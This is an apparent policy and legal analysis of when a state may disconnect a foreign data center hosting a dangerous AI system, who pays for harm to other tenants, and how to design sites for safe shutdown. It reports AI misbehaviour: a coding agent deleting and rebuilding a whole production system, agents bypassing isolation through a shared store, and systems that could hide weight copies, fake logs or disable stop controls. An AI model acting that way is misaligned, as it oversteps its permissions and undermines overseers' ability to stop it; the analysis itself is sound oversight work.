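Cutting connectivity has a 90% chance of stopping the system, so it prevents 0.9 × *p* × 100,000 deaths on average and causes 20. The two figures are equal when *p* is about 0.02%, or one chance in 4,500. Above that level, disconnecting the site leads to fewer deaths on average than doing nothing. The last column of the table shows how often governments would act against a harmless system if they always acted at that probability.

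| *p* | Deaths prevented on average | Expected deaths among other users | False alarms for each real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 20 | 9,999 |
| 0.022% | 20 | 20 | About 4,500 |
| 1% | 900 | 20 | 99 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 20 | 9 |
| 60% | 54,000 | 20 | Fewer than 1 |

The break-even point depends on two other uncertain figures. V's estimate of 20 deaths is a guess. If the true figure were 200, the break-even probability would be about 0.2%. The 90% chance of success may also be too high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people trying to stop an AI system need to know which consequences a shutdown can still prevent. If the system had already planted programs elsewhere that would cause nine-tenths of the deaths, disconnecting the site could prevent only the remaining tenth. Under both assumptions, the break-even probability would be about 2%.

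### What counts as proof of a future danger

The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity in the Danube dams case partly because the danger to the environment was too uncertain. It held that "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough, and that imminence "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". A distant danger can still be imminent if the evidence at the time shows that it is "certain and inevitable".

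Hungary weakened its own case by repeatedly asking for more studies. A committee of its Academy of Sciences had also reported that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring. V could have the same problem if its experts recorded their doubts.

Governments word the standard differently. In the statements that CCDCOE collected, the Netherlands requires damage to be "imminent and objectively verifiable", while the Czech Republic requires a peril "clearly established on the basis of the evidence reasonably available at the time". The Dutch wording would make it hard for V to rely on secret intelligence that nobody else could check. Under the Czech wording, V might succeed even if its evidence later turned out to be wrong.

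Neither government gives a percentage. International tribunals tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence", which CCDCOE's *Scenario 21* explains as showing that a claim is substantially more likely than not to be true. It adds that the exact standard is unsettled. If V had to meet this standard to prove that 100,000 people would die, *p* would have to be well over 50%, more than 2,000 times the break-even probability.

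V's better argument is that it must prove there was a danger, not that the harm would have happened. An unexploded bomb under a school is a danger even if it has only a 10% chance of going off. The International Court of Justice has said that the word "peril" evokes the idea of risk. *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann 2023) draws on the legal scholar James Crawford to explain that a court can review whether a peril existed, but that no state can be completely certain how likely or grave it is. A state therefore needs some room for judgment.

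On this reading, V would need strong proof of certain facts, for example that the system had escaped its developer's control, was running at the site and could operate the valves of a chemical plant. If experts then put the chance of mass deaths at 10%, a court might still find that the peril was established. The Danube judgment is compatible with such a finding but sets no minimum probability.

The danger is easier to prove in Lahmann's own example, in which malware raises the pressure in a Norwegian gas pipeline and technicians estimate that the pipe will burst within hours. Anyone can check the pressure readings, but V would have no comparable measurement of what an AI system was about to do.

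Judges would have good reason to reject a claim based on a *p* of 0.02%. Nobody can measure a probability that small for an event that has never happened. V's experts could not tell one chance in 4,500 from one in 45,000, and at the lower probability V would kill ten times as many people as it could expect to save. A rule that accepted the claim would apply to every other government too, and almost any of them could find a foreign dam or laboratory with a 0.02% chance of causing a disaster.

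However, a very strict standard can lead to more deaths than it prevents. If *p* is 10% and V has to wait until catastrophe is more likely than not, V must accept 9,000 more deaths on average to spare 20 people. This is a strong reason to demand solid proof of the facts but accept a lower probability of catastrophe.

### If V makes an honest mistake

*Scenario 21* describes a state that attacks another's power grid and plants evidence against a third country. The victim then retaliates against that country. CCDCOE concludes that the victim is responsible for its retaliation, because the ILC Articles do not list mistake of fact as an excuse and none of the listed excuses depends on what a state believed. A dangerous AI system might also plant false evidence.

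In self-defense, the effect of a mistake is less clear. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020 after its forces reportedly mistook the plane for a missile. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) describes competing rules, including one that excuses any honest mistake and another that also requires the mistake to be reasonable. Under the first, V would benefit from not checking its evidence. According to the publisher's summary of Hernández Páez's *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* (2024), lawyers have not yet fully worked out the consequences of such mistakes.

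The Czech wording seems to conflict with CCDCOE's conclusion, but the two may apply to different errors. If V had good evidence of a 10% risk, it does not lose its excuse merely because the harm did not occur, just as a bomb that fails to explode was still dangerous. But if a forged log led V to disconnect the wrong data center, there was no danger at that site. V would then have no excuse on CCDCOE's approach, though a court that applied the Czech wording might be more lenient.

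### The expected-value argument

The argument for disconnecting the site whenever *p* exceeds 0.02% needs three premises:

1. V should choose the option that leads to the fewest deaths on average.
2. Every death counts equally, whoever causes it and wherever the victim lives.
3. V's estimates are good enough to calculate with.

If *p* is near 0.02%, the third premise is false for the reasons already given. The premise is more plausible if *p* is 10%, because the estimate of V could be 100 times too high and the true value would still be above the break-even point.

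H could object to the first premise that V decides only once, so averages are no comfort to the patients. V could answer that governments will face many such decisions, and that a policy of minimizing average deaths should save lives over time, though that may take a very long time. If governments disconnected 100 sites at a *p* of 0.1%, they would kill 2,000 patients on average, and there would be a 90% chance that none of the 100 systems was dangerous. The policy would still be right on average, because the small chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth 9,000 lives, but the public would probably see only the patients' deaths.

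### Why precaution condemns both choices

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle obliges states to regulate AI. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. They argue that it is a general principle of international law, although lawyers still debate its exact content.

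V could use the principle to justify disconnecting the site, since 100,000 deaths would be irreversible. H could use it to oppose the disconnection, because the deaths of patients would also be irreversible and nobody knows how many there would be. Applied to both harms, the principle forbids V both to disconnect the site and to wait.

V might reply that precaution should apply to the larger harm. But a larger harm may also be much less likely, so V would have to compare probabilities too, and would then be using expected value again. V could instead ignore probabilities and avoid the worst possible outcome, but then it would have to do nothing. Disconnection fails 10% of the time, so the worst outcome of trying it is that patients die and the AI system still kills 100,000 people.

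Precaution is more useful before a crisis. Druzin and colleagues use it to support regulation, and Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, interpret it as requiring a structured search for evidence. A government can fund better tests, or make developers keep records of what their systems do, without cutting any hospital off from cloud services.

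### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If V multiplies probability by harm, it can always justify disconnection by imagining a larger catastrophe, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose an adviser says the AI system might kill all eight billion people on Earth. The break-even probability then falls to about one in 360 million. Nobody could show that the true chance is lower, so the adviser's claim would justify disconnection however weak the evidence for it was.

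Small risks add up, so ignoring every probability below some limit, such as 0.1%, can leave a large total risk. If 1,000 sites each had an independent 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe and governments ignored them all, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39%.

Poor evidence for a probability is a better reason to discount it than its small size. Engineers can reasonably ground aircraft over a tiny chance of failure if they have tested the part and counted the failures, but V has no comparable test or failure data for AI catastrophes.

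V must count the unlikely disasters that disconnecting the AI system might cause, as well as those the system itself might cause. H could mistake the disconnection for the start of an attack. If disconnecting therefore has a one in 5,000 chance of causing a war that kills 100,000 people, V should add 20 expected deaths to the harm from disconnecting, which doubles the break-even probability.

### Whether the patients' deaths count for more

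Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. They may also give more weight to harming a known person than to a small risk spread over a large population. Both ideas favor protecting the patients, but neither is as decisive as it first appears.

V would know which hospitals it was cutting off but not which patients would die. Each of the 20,000 patients assumed earlier has on average a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because of the shutdown. If V has ten million residents and *p* is 1%, each resident has on average a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying because of the AI system. The shutdown would therefore increase the average patient's risk of death by more than it would reduce the average resident's.

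If V must give priority to the person with the most at stake, it should not disconnect the site until *p* reaches about 11%. But if the AI system threatened only one city of 100,000 people, every resident would face the full risk, and the same rule would allow disconnection at about 0.11%. The number of expected deaths would be the same in both cases. It is hard to see why V should tolerate a hundred times the danger merely because the potential victims are more spread out.

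The difference between killing and failing to save is easier to defend, because V would itself be endangering people who threatened nobody. But if V counted each death it causes as ten deaths it fails to prevent, the break-even probability would rise only to about 0.2%. To raise it to 50%, V would have to count each patient's death as 2,250 deaths it fails to prevent. Concern for the patients therefore cannot explain a rule that catastrophe must be more likely than not.

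### What warning signs could prove

V could not get a value for *p* from experts' general forecasts. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That result doesn't show how likely they thought the catastrophe was, and it concerns AI in general rather than one system at one site. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe this century is 10%, and that if it happens, it will begin with one of 1,000 similar escapes. The average chance that a given escape leads to catastrophe is then 0.01%, which is below the break-even point. V would need evidence about the system in H to justify a higher figure.

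Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties of AI systems that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which they say describes the evidence and is not a probability. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would hold in real use. They found only two studies of autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself, and the results conflicted.

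That review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it may understate what current systems can do. Uuk and colleagues also warn that researchers may never get realistic evidence about the most dangerous behavior, because testing it in the real world would be irresponsible. If a court insisted on such evidence, it might not get it until the catastrophe had happened.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a warning scale from 0 to 5, based on seven indicators that include deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources. At Level 1, researchers have seen the signs only in experiments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in deployed systems, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and the harm is large. V could easily prove there was a danger at Level 5, but by then many people might already be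 dead. The lower levels mostly describe how common the signs are, so they would not show that the system in H was dangerous.

The Institute also argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. That is a good reason to spend money and attention on the problem, but it does not mean that every suspicious system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

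More specific evidence may exist, but companies hold much of it. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 traces that an uncontrolled system might leave. One of the most valuable is a system copying itself across cloud infrastructure. Outsiders are unlikely to see this in public data, but a regulator with access to companies' records would have a good chance of seeing it. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that no one can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone. In the example, the provider that refused to help V would have the best evidence.

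Some warning signs also fit ordinary accidents. Bollinger and colleagues describe an AWS coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It decided to delete and rebuild the whole working system, causing a 13-hour outage that could have looked like sabotage from outside.

When dangerous systems are rare, even a good warning sign can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one suspicious incident in 1,000 involves a dangerous system, and a warning sign appears in 90% of dangerous cases and 1% of harmless ones. If V sees the sign, the chance that the system is dangerous is only about 8%. That is far above the break-even probability but far below what a strict court might require. A second, independent sign that is equally reliable would raise the chance to about 89%.

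If V has an hour, spending it looking for a second sign could therefore be very valuable. But the second sign has to be independent of the first. Two reports based on the same server log are one piece of evidence, and an AI system that could alter the log could fake both.

### Who should judge the danger

V has to make the first decision, but the International Court of Justice said that a state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether the conditions are met. The Court's review is too slow to protect patients, since it ruled in 1997 on decisions Hungary made in 1989.

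H, the provider and the AI system's developer could judge sooner, but all three might lose money or prestige from a shutdown. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body independent of AI developers and of any single country. It could work with government AI safety institutes to access closed data. Such a body could tell V and H within hours whether the evidence was genuine, though V would still have to decide how many deaths to risk.

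Its findings would need to be concrete. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control to different degrees, and one group may lose it while another keeps it. The paper concludes that AI far below superhuman ability can already cause some loss of control. By this definition, V could truthfully report a loss of control that endangered nobody. A monitor should instead report which machines the system had entered, what it could operate from there and whether its developer could still stop it.

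### When the danger is a pretext

During the drafting of the ILC Articles, Britain warned that the plea of necessity would be "open to very serious abuse", as Lahmann recounts. Some scholars objected that the plea would favor powerful states. An AI emergency would give a government an unusually convenient pretext. If V disconnected 4,000 accelerators in H, it might also cripple a company that competes with V's own AI developers, and V could say that its evidence was too sensitive to publish.

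A low threshold would make this easier, because nobody can disprove a claim that *p* is 0.02%, whereas investigators can check whether a system entered a particular chemical plant's computers. Other governments should also be suspicious if V left similar systems running at home, or kept the site offline after technicians had isolated the 500 servers. They could also ask whether V would have cut off its own hospitals on the same evidence.

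H could abuse the standard of proof too. To protect a profitable AI company, it might demand server logs as proof when only the provider in H could supply them, and then refuse to make the provider hand them over. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which concerned mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory where any direct evidence was likely to be. If H withheld the logs, V could ask a court for the same freedom to rely on indirect evidence.

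## Who pays when a justified shutdown harms outsiders

Suppose that acting state V disconnects the site in host state H, the AI system stops, and a court later accepts that V had good grounds. But the shutdown also caused the deaths of patients in third state T and financial losses at the bank there. International law has no settled general rule on whether V must pay for this harm. The answer depends partly on whether V's defense made the shutdown lawful or only excused it.

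### Lawful acts and excused acts

A defense is a justification if it makes an act lawful, and an excuse if the act remains wrongful but the state escapes some or all of the consequences. If V's shutdown was lawful, V owes no reparation, so T can claim payment only under a separate rule. If the shutdown was wrongful but excused, V might still have to pay.

Paddeu writes in *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity* that most governments that support the plea of necessity treat it as a justification. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that experts disagree about whether necessity is still a right or only suspends a state's responsibility. The International Court of Justice used language that fits an excuse better in the Danube dams case, writing that a state of necessity would not have meant that Hungary had complied with its treaty, only that Hungary would not incur responsibility.

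Even a lawful act can carry a duty to pay. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a crew kept its ship tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove the ship against the dock. The state's Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. V would likewise have protected its own people by harming T's patients. But the ruling is the law of only one US state, and T would need a rule of international law.

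### What Article 27 leaves open

Under Article 27 of the ILC Articles, V must comply with its obligations again once the danger has passed. Relying on a defense is also "without prejudice" to compensation for material loss, meaning that the article leaves open whether V owes any. The International Law Commission worried that a state might otherwise shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent third state. But it did not specify when compensation is owed, and left V to reach an agreement with the states it had harmed.

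Material loss covers less than the damage a wrongdoer must repair. In its commentary on reparation, the Commission describes material damage as loss that can be measured in money and counts the loss of loved ones as moral damage. A family in T might therefore recover a dead patient's lost earnings but nothing for grief. If the patient had retired, the family might recover very little.

Hungary told the International Court of Justice that it would owe Slovakia compensation even if its plea of necessity succeeded. The plea failed, so the Court did not have to decide whether the law requires compensation when such a plea succeeds. It held that Hungary and Slovakia each owed the other compensation for wrongful acts, and suggested that they cancel their claims. Hungary's concession is weak evidence of a general duty to compensate, because it shows only what one government accepted.

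Argentina took the opposite position after its economic crisis, when foreign investors in its gas industry sued it under investment treaties. In the CMS case of 2005, the arbitrators rejected Argentina's plea of necessity but added that a successful plea would not have spared it from paying compensation. A review committee later called this a manifest error, because Article 27 creates no duty to pay. The error had not affected the result, so Argentina still owed $133.2 million. In the LG&E case, different arbitrators accepted that necessity covered a period of about 17 months and awarded nothing for that period. Argentina had to pay $57.4 million for other losses.

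Paddeu calls the LG&E reasoning circular. The arbitrators denied compensation because necessity made Argentina's conduct lawful, but the dispute was whether a state must pay for lawful conduct. Paddeu also criticizes the EDF case, in which the arbitrators made compensation, or a return to normal when possible, a condition of pleading necessity. A committee upheld this because necessity is temporary. Paddeu answers with the example of a state that owes another state ten tonnes of rice a month and misses five deliveries during an emergency. It must resume deliveries afterwards, but that does not settle who bears the cost of the missing rice. Similarly, V's duty to reconnect the site does not settle who pays for the hours offline.

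Paddeu counts just over a dozen governments that have expressed a view on the duty to compensate. Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom accepted that it could arise in cases of necessity, while France and Chile rejected it. Paddeu concludes that customary law contains no such duty. That seems right for now, since a customary rule needs wide support from states, but it leaves T with little recourse except negotiation.

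The Commission is now studying compensation for wrongful acts, and Chile has asked it to also cover Article 27. Mario Oyarzábal, an Argentine member, supported the request in July 2026. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026), he argues that leaving the parties to agree on payment made sense between states, but not when a private investor takes a state to arbitration.

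### What V owes under each defense

| V's defense | Owed to H | Owed to T and third state G |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | Nothing if H attacked V; unsettled if it did not | Unsettled |
| Countermeasure | Normally nothing | Full reparation if V breached a duty to them; nothing for incidental loss |
| Plea of necessity | Possibly material loss | Possibly material loss |
| Any of these, if the defense fails because the measure was disproportionate | Full reparation | Full reparation if V breached a duty to them |

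T could be better off if V relies on a countermeasure, because that defense works only against H. But V could use a different defense against T. Schaller suggests in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* that necessity might excuse a countermeasure's effects on third states. If it did, T's claim would shrink from full reparation to possible compensation for material loss.

Full reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences" of the wrongful act, in the words of a 1928 judgment about a factory at Chorzów in Poland. In *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, Paparinskis takes the traditional standard from the same case, under which the wrongdoer pays the value of whatever it cannot restore, plus any further loss. V would then also owe the families something for their grief.

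Suppose V cut the power, killing 60 people, when it could lawfully have cut only connectivity, which would have killed 20. V could argue that it owes compensation for only the extra 40 deaths, since 20 people would have died anyway. H and T could reply that the whole power cut was wrongful. The Danube judgment favors them, because the International Court of Justice held that Hungary was entitled to compensation for the damage from the river's diversion and mentioned no deduction for damage that a smaller, lawful response would have caused.

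Claimants would also have to prove that the shutdown caused their loss. Oyarzábal notes that the International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 patients would have died during those hours anyway, and the shutdown raises the number to 420. If nothing distinguishes the extra deaths from the others, the chance that the shutdown killed any particular patient who died is below 5%. A court that demanded proof for each patient would award nothing, even if statisticians were sure that 20 people had died because of V. It could award a lump sum instead. In 2022, the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay $225 million for harm to people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although the evidence of how many had died was incomplete.

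### Liability without wrongdoing

Governments have sometimes agreed in advance to pay for accidents regardless of fault. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and cleanup. Although the treaty's strict liability gave Canada a strong claim, it settled for about half. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

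No such treaty covers data centers. The closest general text is the Commission's 2006 set of principles for hazardous activities that cause harm across borders. Under these principles, states should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. They should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require it to carry insurance or other financial security, and provide further money if these measures are not enough.

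The principles are not binding, and they apply more easily to people harmed directly by the AI system than to the patients whose hospital lost its records. V's residents could describe the AI system as a hazardous activity in H. T's patients would have to show either that the shutdown was a hazardous activity or that the harm from it still resulted from the AI system. The Commission had physical dangers such as chemical leaks in mind, so the principles probably would not cover a bank's lost business.

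### Payments without an admission of liability

Governments often pay after a deadly mistake while denying that the law requires it. The US Navy shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 per death. At that rate, V would pay about $5 million for 20 deaths and $15 million for 60.

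The United States also paid after its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people and injuring at least 20. It agreed to pay $4.5 million to the families and the injured, and later $28 million for the building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to US diplomatic buildings.

These payments are a useful guide to what V might offer T, but they do not prove a legal duty to pay, because the United States was careful not to admit one. They also depend on politics, so a hospital in a small country might wait much longer than one in a powerful country. Iran, which sued at the International Court of Justice, waited almost eight years for a settlement, whereas China, a much more powerful country, had an agreement on the casualties within three months.

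### Who could bring a claim

T could claim from V for the harm to its patients and, if V violated its sovereignty, for its own injury. G could make a similar claim over its registry. A government that claims on behalf of its nationals controls the claim. It may drop the claim for diplomatic reasons, and international law generally does not require it to pass on any money it recovers. The right to claim for a company's losses normally belongs to the state where the company is incorporated, so if the cloud provider is incorporated in a fourth country, neither H nor T could usually claim for the provider's losses. Even a government with a strong case needs a court or tribunal whose authority V has accepted.

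The hospital and the bank could try suing V in T's courts, but state immunity generally protects a government from being sued in foreign courts over its official acts. Many countries make an exception for deaths, injuries and property damage on their own territory. Under the 2004 UN convention on immunity, which is not yet in force, that exception applies only if the person responsible was in the country at the time, and V's technicians would have been in V. In 2017, a US appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had infected an American's computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad.

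If H ordered the shutdown, the provider may also be able to take H to arbitration under an investment treaty between H and the provider's home country, as the gas investors did with Argentina. The provider could rarely use such a treaty against V, because its investment is in H.

Customers would recover little by claiming under their cloud contracts. Providers usually offer a credit against the monthly bill and exclude events beyond their reasonable control. If a bank paid $100,000 a month and its contract gave a 10% credit, it would get a $10,000 credit, even if the outage had cost it $5 million. It might get nothing if the provider showed that a foreign government had caused the outage.

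Insurance has similar gaps. Policies for lost business often pay only after a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours, so a six-hour shutdown might not qualify. Most also exclude losses from war. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that an exclusion for warlike acts did not apply. Insurers now also write exclusions for state-backed cyber operations. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude at least the operations that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Such an exclusion could apply to V's shutdown even though V meant to protect people.

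### Charging the developer, the host state or a common fund

The AI system's developer is the obvious party to hold liable. It created the danger, hoped to profit from it and could have prevented it most cheaply. The developer might object that V disconnected the hospitals, but many legal systems hold a person who creates a danger responsible for harm from a reasonable attempt to stop it. A fair division would make the developer pay for the harm from a proportionate shutdown and V for any excess. If V cut the power when cutting connectivity would have been enough, the developer would pay for the 20 deaths that cutting connectivity would have caused, and V for the other 40.

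A draft bill in the US Congress would make developers liable for some unintended harm, but even a clear rule would not guarantee that those harmed get paid. The developer might be bankrupt, or the system might be an adapted copy of a model the developer gave away years earlier.

The case for charging H is strong if H ignored warnings about the site. If H did nothing wrong, charging it would make every country with large data centers insure its neighbors' hospitals, and H might respond by refusing to host foreign tenants. H should still help cover any uncompensated losses if it let a developer operate without insurance. The 2006 principles take a similar approach.

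A fund agreed in advance would pay victims even if nobody could identify or collect from the responsible party. Oil spill compensation is one model. After the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, governments made tanker owners liable for spills without proof of fault, up to a limit, and required them to insure. A separate fund, financed by companies that receive oil shipped by sea, covers losses above the limit. Governments could finance a similar fund for AI by charging developers according to how many accelerators they use. Countries without large developers might still object to joining if they had to help manage the risk, and developers would object to paying for their competitors' failures.

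Someone would also have to judge the claims. *International Claims Commissions as Reparations* (Giorgetti, 2025) treats commissions set up for this purpose as a form of reparation. The largest, for Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants but did not make its last payment until 2022. A fund for shutdowns could pay hospitals and bereaved families a fixed sum within weeks and judge businesses' claims later.

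### Whether a duty to pay would deter V

Oyarzábal supports a safeguard against crippling compensation and warns that the prospect of large awards can discourage governments from protecting the public. At the rate paid for the Iran Air deaths, compensation for 20 deaths would be $5 million, which would hardly deter a government whose own hospitals were under attack. Having to pay billions of dollars for lost business might deter it, which is a reason to cap compensation for business losses but not payments to patients' families.

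The deeper problem is that V would pay for the harm while other countries shared the benefit. Suppose the provider has refused to help, and the AI system will kill 500 people, only 10 of them in V. Suppose also that V cares only about its own residents and considers having to pay for one death as bad as losing one resident.

| Rule | V's net gain from cutting connectivity | V's net gain from cutting power | V's choice |
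|---|---|---|---|
| V pays nothing | 9 lives | 9.5 lives | Cut power |
| V pays for every death it causes | −11 | −50.5 | Do nothing |
| V pays 2%, and a fund pays the rest | 8.6 | 8.3 | Cut connectivity |

Cutting connectivity is the best choice for everyone taken together, because it saves 430 more people than it kills, compared with 415 for cutting the power. V makes that choice only under the last rule, where it pays 2% of the bill, the same as its share of the lives at risk.

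No government could calculate its share so exactly during an emergency. But a fund could set V's contribution at a small percentage beforehand and raise it if V skipped a narrower measure that would have worked. V would then have a reason to ask the provider first, and T's hospitals would not have to wait for the two governments to agree on who was to blame.

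## Building data centers so that an emergency shutdown harms fewer people

Whether acting state V may lawfully stop the AI system depends partly on what else stops with it. Engineers decide much of this years before a crisis, when they lay out a building's power lines and networks. V has to justify 60 expected deaths if it can cut power only to the whole site, but may have almost none to justify if the AI system's servers have their own breaker.

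*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic had no control that could sort users by nationality, so it complied with this narrow order by withdrawing both models from everyone. It then restored access in stages, ending with a worldwide release on July 1.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. Preparation could therefore save lives among both other tenants and the people the AI system threatens.

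### Separate halls, power and networks

Providers often keep AI accelerators in separate halls already, but for a shutdown, it matters more that the equipment supplying those halls is separate. An AI cluster needs its own breakers, backup generators, cooling and fiber links so that someone can cut it off without affecting servers that hospitals use.

Separating the two parts of the site requires more spare equipment because they can no longer share it. Suppose the AI cluster in the example uses 6 megawatts, the other machines use 4, and each generator supplies 2. With one spare per system, a shared system needs six generators, while separate systems need four and three, or seven in total. The provider also cannot rent idle machines in the AI hall to ordinary customers without undoing the separation.

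An extra generator costs little compared with 4,000 accelerators. But rewiring an existing site would cost much more than wiring a new one this way, so a government could reasonably require separation at new sites first.

An AI cluster should have its own software store, login service and control plane, because separate cables alone do not isolate it from the rest of the site. Perez reports that during OpenAI's tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components, which they were meant to read but not change. If these services were separate, an operator's wrong command in an emergency could stop accelerator servers but could not disconnect a hospital that uses the rest of the site.

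### Stop controls for each cluster

Someone on duty also has to be able to operate the switch quickly. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to restricting AI work at the level of a data center. They give chips that enforce limits themselves their lowest grade, which they reserve for technology without even working prototypes. A breaker and a network switch for each cluster would be a more practical place to start.

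A rival company or a hostile government could use these controls to stop legitimate work, and a dangerous AI system might try to disable them. Perez recommends using equipment that the AI system cannot influence to authenticate every stop command and check that the sender has the authority to give it. Gruetzemacher proposes that large power systems have physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass by hacking, and that restarting the systems require two people. A cluster's breaker could work the same way.

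Gruetzemacher also argues that if an automatic breaker is itself compromised, it should disconnect the system by default. On a shared power line, an attacker could exploit that rule to cut off hospitals by tampering with one device. On a line that serves only the AI cluster, the same attack would stop only the developer's work. Separate supplies therefore make stop controls much less dangerous if attackers misuse them.

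### Standby systems for hospitals and payments

Separation helps less if the AI system has broken into other tenants' machines and V has to disconnect the whole site. The harm then depends on whether hospitals and banks can keep working without the site. A full standby can nearly double a hospital's computing costs, because a second set of machines must always be ready. Perez proposes a more limited duty for hospitals, banks and utilities. During an AI-related interruption, they would have to maintain a defined minimum of service, such as enough to triage patients, authorize payments or supply water.

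In the European Union, banks have more detailed continuity duties than hospitals. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to plan how to leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. Hospitals come under a broader cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires backups, disaster recovery and crisis management but does not set a yearly test. In the United States, rules for hospitals, power companies and banks cover emergency operations and recovery, but Perez points out that none requires an institution to be able to provide its service without AI.

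A test is useful only if it resembles the emergency. A hospital that restores one file from a backup learns little about how it would cope with losing an entire cloud region. It should block its own access to the region, including the login service, and have staff work from the standby system for several hours. A bank should test card payments the same way.

### Records of critical tenants and model copies

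V cannot warn hospitals that it does not know about. DORA offers a partial model for a register, because it requires each financial firm to list its contracts with technology suppliers, mark those that support critical functions and make the list available to its regulator. But these lists record the country where a supplier stores data, not the building. An emergency register would also need to record the availability zone, a contact who answers at night, the date of the last successful standby test and how many hours the service can safely be offline.

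Ransomware gangs could use such a register to choose their victims. Governments could limit the damage from a theft by keeping separate national lists, so that a thief who broke into one state's system would get only that state's list. Third state T would hold the names of its own hospitals and the code of the zone that each one uses. Before a shutdown, host state H would send T the zone code and the expected duration, and T would estimate the harm and alert the hospitals. Resellers would have to tell customers which zone their systems run in, since a clinic may not otherwise know where its appointment system runs.

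Providers could also record which servers have loaded an AI model's weights, where they have stored copies, and when anyone has transferred a file large enough to contain them. In the earlier example, V had only a 35% chance of ending the threat through the provider, given a 50% chance of a hidden copy. If good records reduced the chance of a hidden copy to 10%, V's chance of success would rise to 63%. If V could use the records to find the copy, V could try to stop it and the original at the same time.

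The provider should keep these records somewhere the AI system cannot alter them, and preferably at another site, since a power cut can corrupt logs. Even complete records would miss copies on machines outside the provider's control. Barnett and colleagues think governments could use existing technology to track chip shipments and inspect data centers, but concentrating AI computing in a few registered sites would take significant effort.

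### Rehearsed shutdowns

A written plan may omit a cooling pump or login server that the AI cluster shares with other tenants. The provider can look for such omissions by switching off the cluster during planned maintenance and checking whether anything else fails. The developer loses a few hours of work during the test. The first test could also disconnect a hospital, so the provider should warn other tenants and have staff ready to restore power.

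A provider needs many rehearsals to show that an emergency shutdown rarely affects other users. If 30 rehearsed shutdowns in a row affect nobody else, the provider can be 95% confident only that the chance of a shutdown affecting others is below about 10%. Showing that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 rehearsals in a row without such a failure. A company with 30 sites of the same design could do ten at each, but a small provider could not collect that much evidence alone.

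Perez argues that before an AI system goes into use, an interruption plan should bind every company needed to stop it, because no single company controls all the places where it might have to be stopped. In the example, the plan would have to include the developer, the provider, the carriers and H's electricity company. Officials also need practice, and a rehearsal would show whether these companies could reach one another in ten minutes.

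### What stop laws require

Few governments have required companies to be able to stop an AI system. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those apply to an AI system while it is running:

- **South Korea:** The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the means to shut down.
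- **Vietnam:** Since March 2026, developers and providers have had to fix, suspend or recall an AI system after a serious incident. Government agencies can also require a suspension.
- **European Union:** The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". The people overseeing the system can use it, but no public authority has the power to.

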